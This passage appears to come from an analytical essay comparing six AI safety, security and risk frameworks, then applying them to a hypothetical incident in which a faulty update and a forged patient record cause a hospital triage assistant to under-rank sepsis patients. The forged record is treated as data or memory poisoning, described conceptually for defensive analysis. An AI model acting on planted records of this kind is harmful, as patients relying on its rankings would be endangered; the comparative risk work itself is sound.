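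| TRiSM for agents | Trust, security | Security is part of what makes a system trustworthy | Partly, as an agent's confidence in its answers | Trustworthiness, explainability, users' experience and coordination | None, as it is a survey of research |
| Security-first | Safety, security | Security is a condition for safety | Not explicit | Anomalies, weaknesses and recovery from attacks | None |
| Cisco | Safety, security | Both are parts of one risk framework | Not explicit | Coverage of attacks and harmful content | None reported |
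| NVIDIA | Safety, security, risk | Security is part of safety | Partly, as variation between runs | Success of attacks | Only on its own research assistant, in simulated attacks |
| ASTRA | Risk, safety (through "safety risk") | Security problems are a kind of safety risk | Yes, as unknown probabilities | Nothing yet, as it classifies risks | None |

None of the six frameworks defines all five terms, and only ASTRA includes missing knowledge in its account of risk. Aven would object that the other five make it too easy to report a guess the same way as a well-supported estimate.

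### One incident in six frameworks

Suppose the triage assistant compares new patients with similar past ones and ignores any record that no doctor has signed. On Sunday, the vendor's update removes this check by mistake. An extortionist has already planted a forged, unsigned record, in which a patient with early signs of sepsis went home healthy without treatment. On Monday night, the assistant ranks six patients with the same signs too low. The nurses find out and stop using it for six months.

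| Framework | Faulty update | Forged record | Nurses stop using the assistant | Likely first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, Risk and Liability | Possible negligence by the vendor | An intentional act by the forger | Trust falls because risk has risen | Stop using the assistant if the risk is at the highest level |
| TRiSM for agents | Poor testing and version control | Poisoned memory | Users become less willing to rely on it | Return to Saturday's version |
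| Security-first | Covered if monitoring detects an anomaly | An attack on the data | A result of weak security | Secure the records |
| Cisco | Not clearly covered, since nobody tampered with the update | An attack on integrity | Not covered | Identify the technique and test for similar attacks |
| NVIDIA | A weakness that an attacker can exploit | Poisoned memory | Not covered | Restrict the assistant or return to Saturday's version |
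| ASTRA | A design flaw | An attack on the data | Partly covered, as a lost public benefit | Release a corrected version |

NVIDIA's framework best explains why the two faults were worse together. In it, Ghosh and colleagues trace how a weakness in one component can harm a user elsewhere in the system, so they would connect the missing check to the forged record. Someone using Cisco's catalogue might find the forgery but overlook the update.

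The frameworks also lead to different actions. Returning to Saturday's version takes minutes and restores the check on signatures, but the extortionist can still get into the records and might forge a signature next time. Securing the records could take days, and until then the faulty version might use other unsigned records. The hospital needs to do both, and should return to Saturday's version first because that protects patients sooner.

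The frameworks conflict more sharply over whether to keep using the assistant. Under the Trust, Risk and Liability framework, a hospital that rated the risk at the highest level would stop using the assistant, as the nurses did. Aggarwal and colleagues would also count the benefits patients lose. Suppose the network misses 10 urgent patients a year with the assistant and 40 without it. Six months without it would then lead to 15 more missed patients, more than twice as many as the incident caused. The nurses were right to stop on Monday night, but the hospital should have repaired the assistant, tested it and shown them the results within days.

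Raza and colleagues distinguish trust from trustworthiness. The repair restores only the assistant's trustworthiness, so if the hospital measured both, it could see that the nurses' trust had not recovered. Mo and colleagues explain why trust fell, but not how to tell when it should rise again.

Unlike any of the six frameworks, STPA would lead the hospital directly to ask why nobody noticed the six patients during the night, because its analysts examine staffing and feedback as well as the software.

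### One framework or several disciplines

The incident supports the case for integration. A safety team that saw only the update might have called it a minor fault, while a security team that saw only the forgery might have expected the signature check to stop it. Chang and colleagues add that a common language makes it easier to report incidents and share information about threats. With the terms joined in one framework, a small clinic also does not have to learn a separate method for each.

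But a common language helps only if it keeps the distinctions people need. NVIDIA uses "safety" and "security" interchangeably, which removes one of those distinctions, and the TRiSM trust score lets charm offset errors. If safety engineers, who study averages, and security specialists, who look for the worst case, also had to share one scale, the hospital might no longer see the reasons behind their judgements.

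The alternative is to keep the disciplines separate and agree on what they exchange, as in the Safety-Security Assurance Framework. But with five teams, ten pairs may need to exchange information, and a hospital could easily neglect one. A shared register would reduce this to five connections, one for each team. Every entry could record what had changed, which assumptions the change might undermine and who had to respond. The vendor's entry for Sunday's update would then list the signature check, and the security team could object before Monday.

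For a large hospital network, separate teams with a shared register seem the better choice, provided one manager can stop an update when the teams disagree. This is a judgement about how people work rather than a finding, since none of the six frameworks comes with a comparison of the two arrangements. The network could compare them itself by having some hospitals use an integrated framework and others the register, staging the same simulated incidents in both groups, and counting how many simulated patients each group missed.
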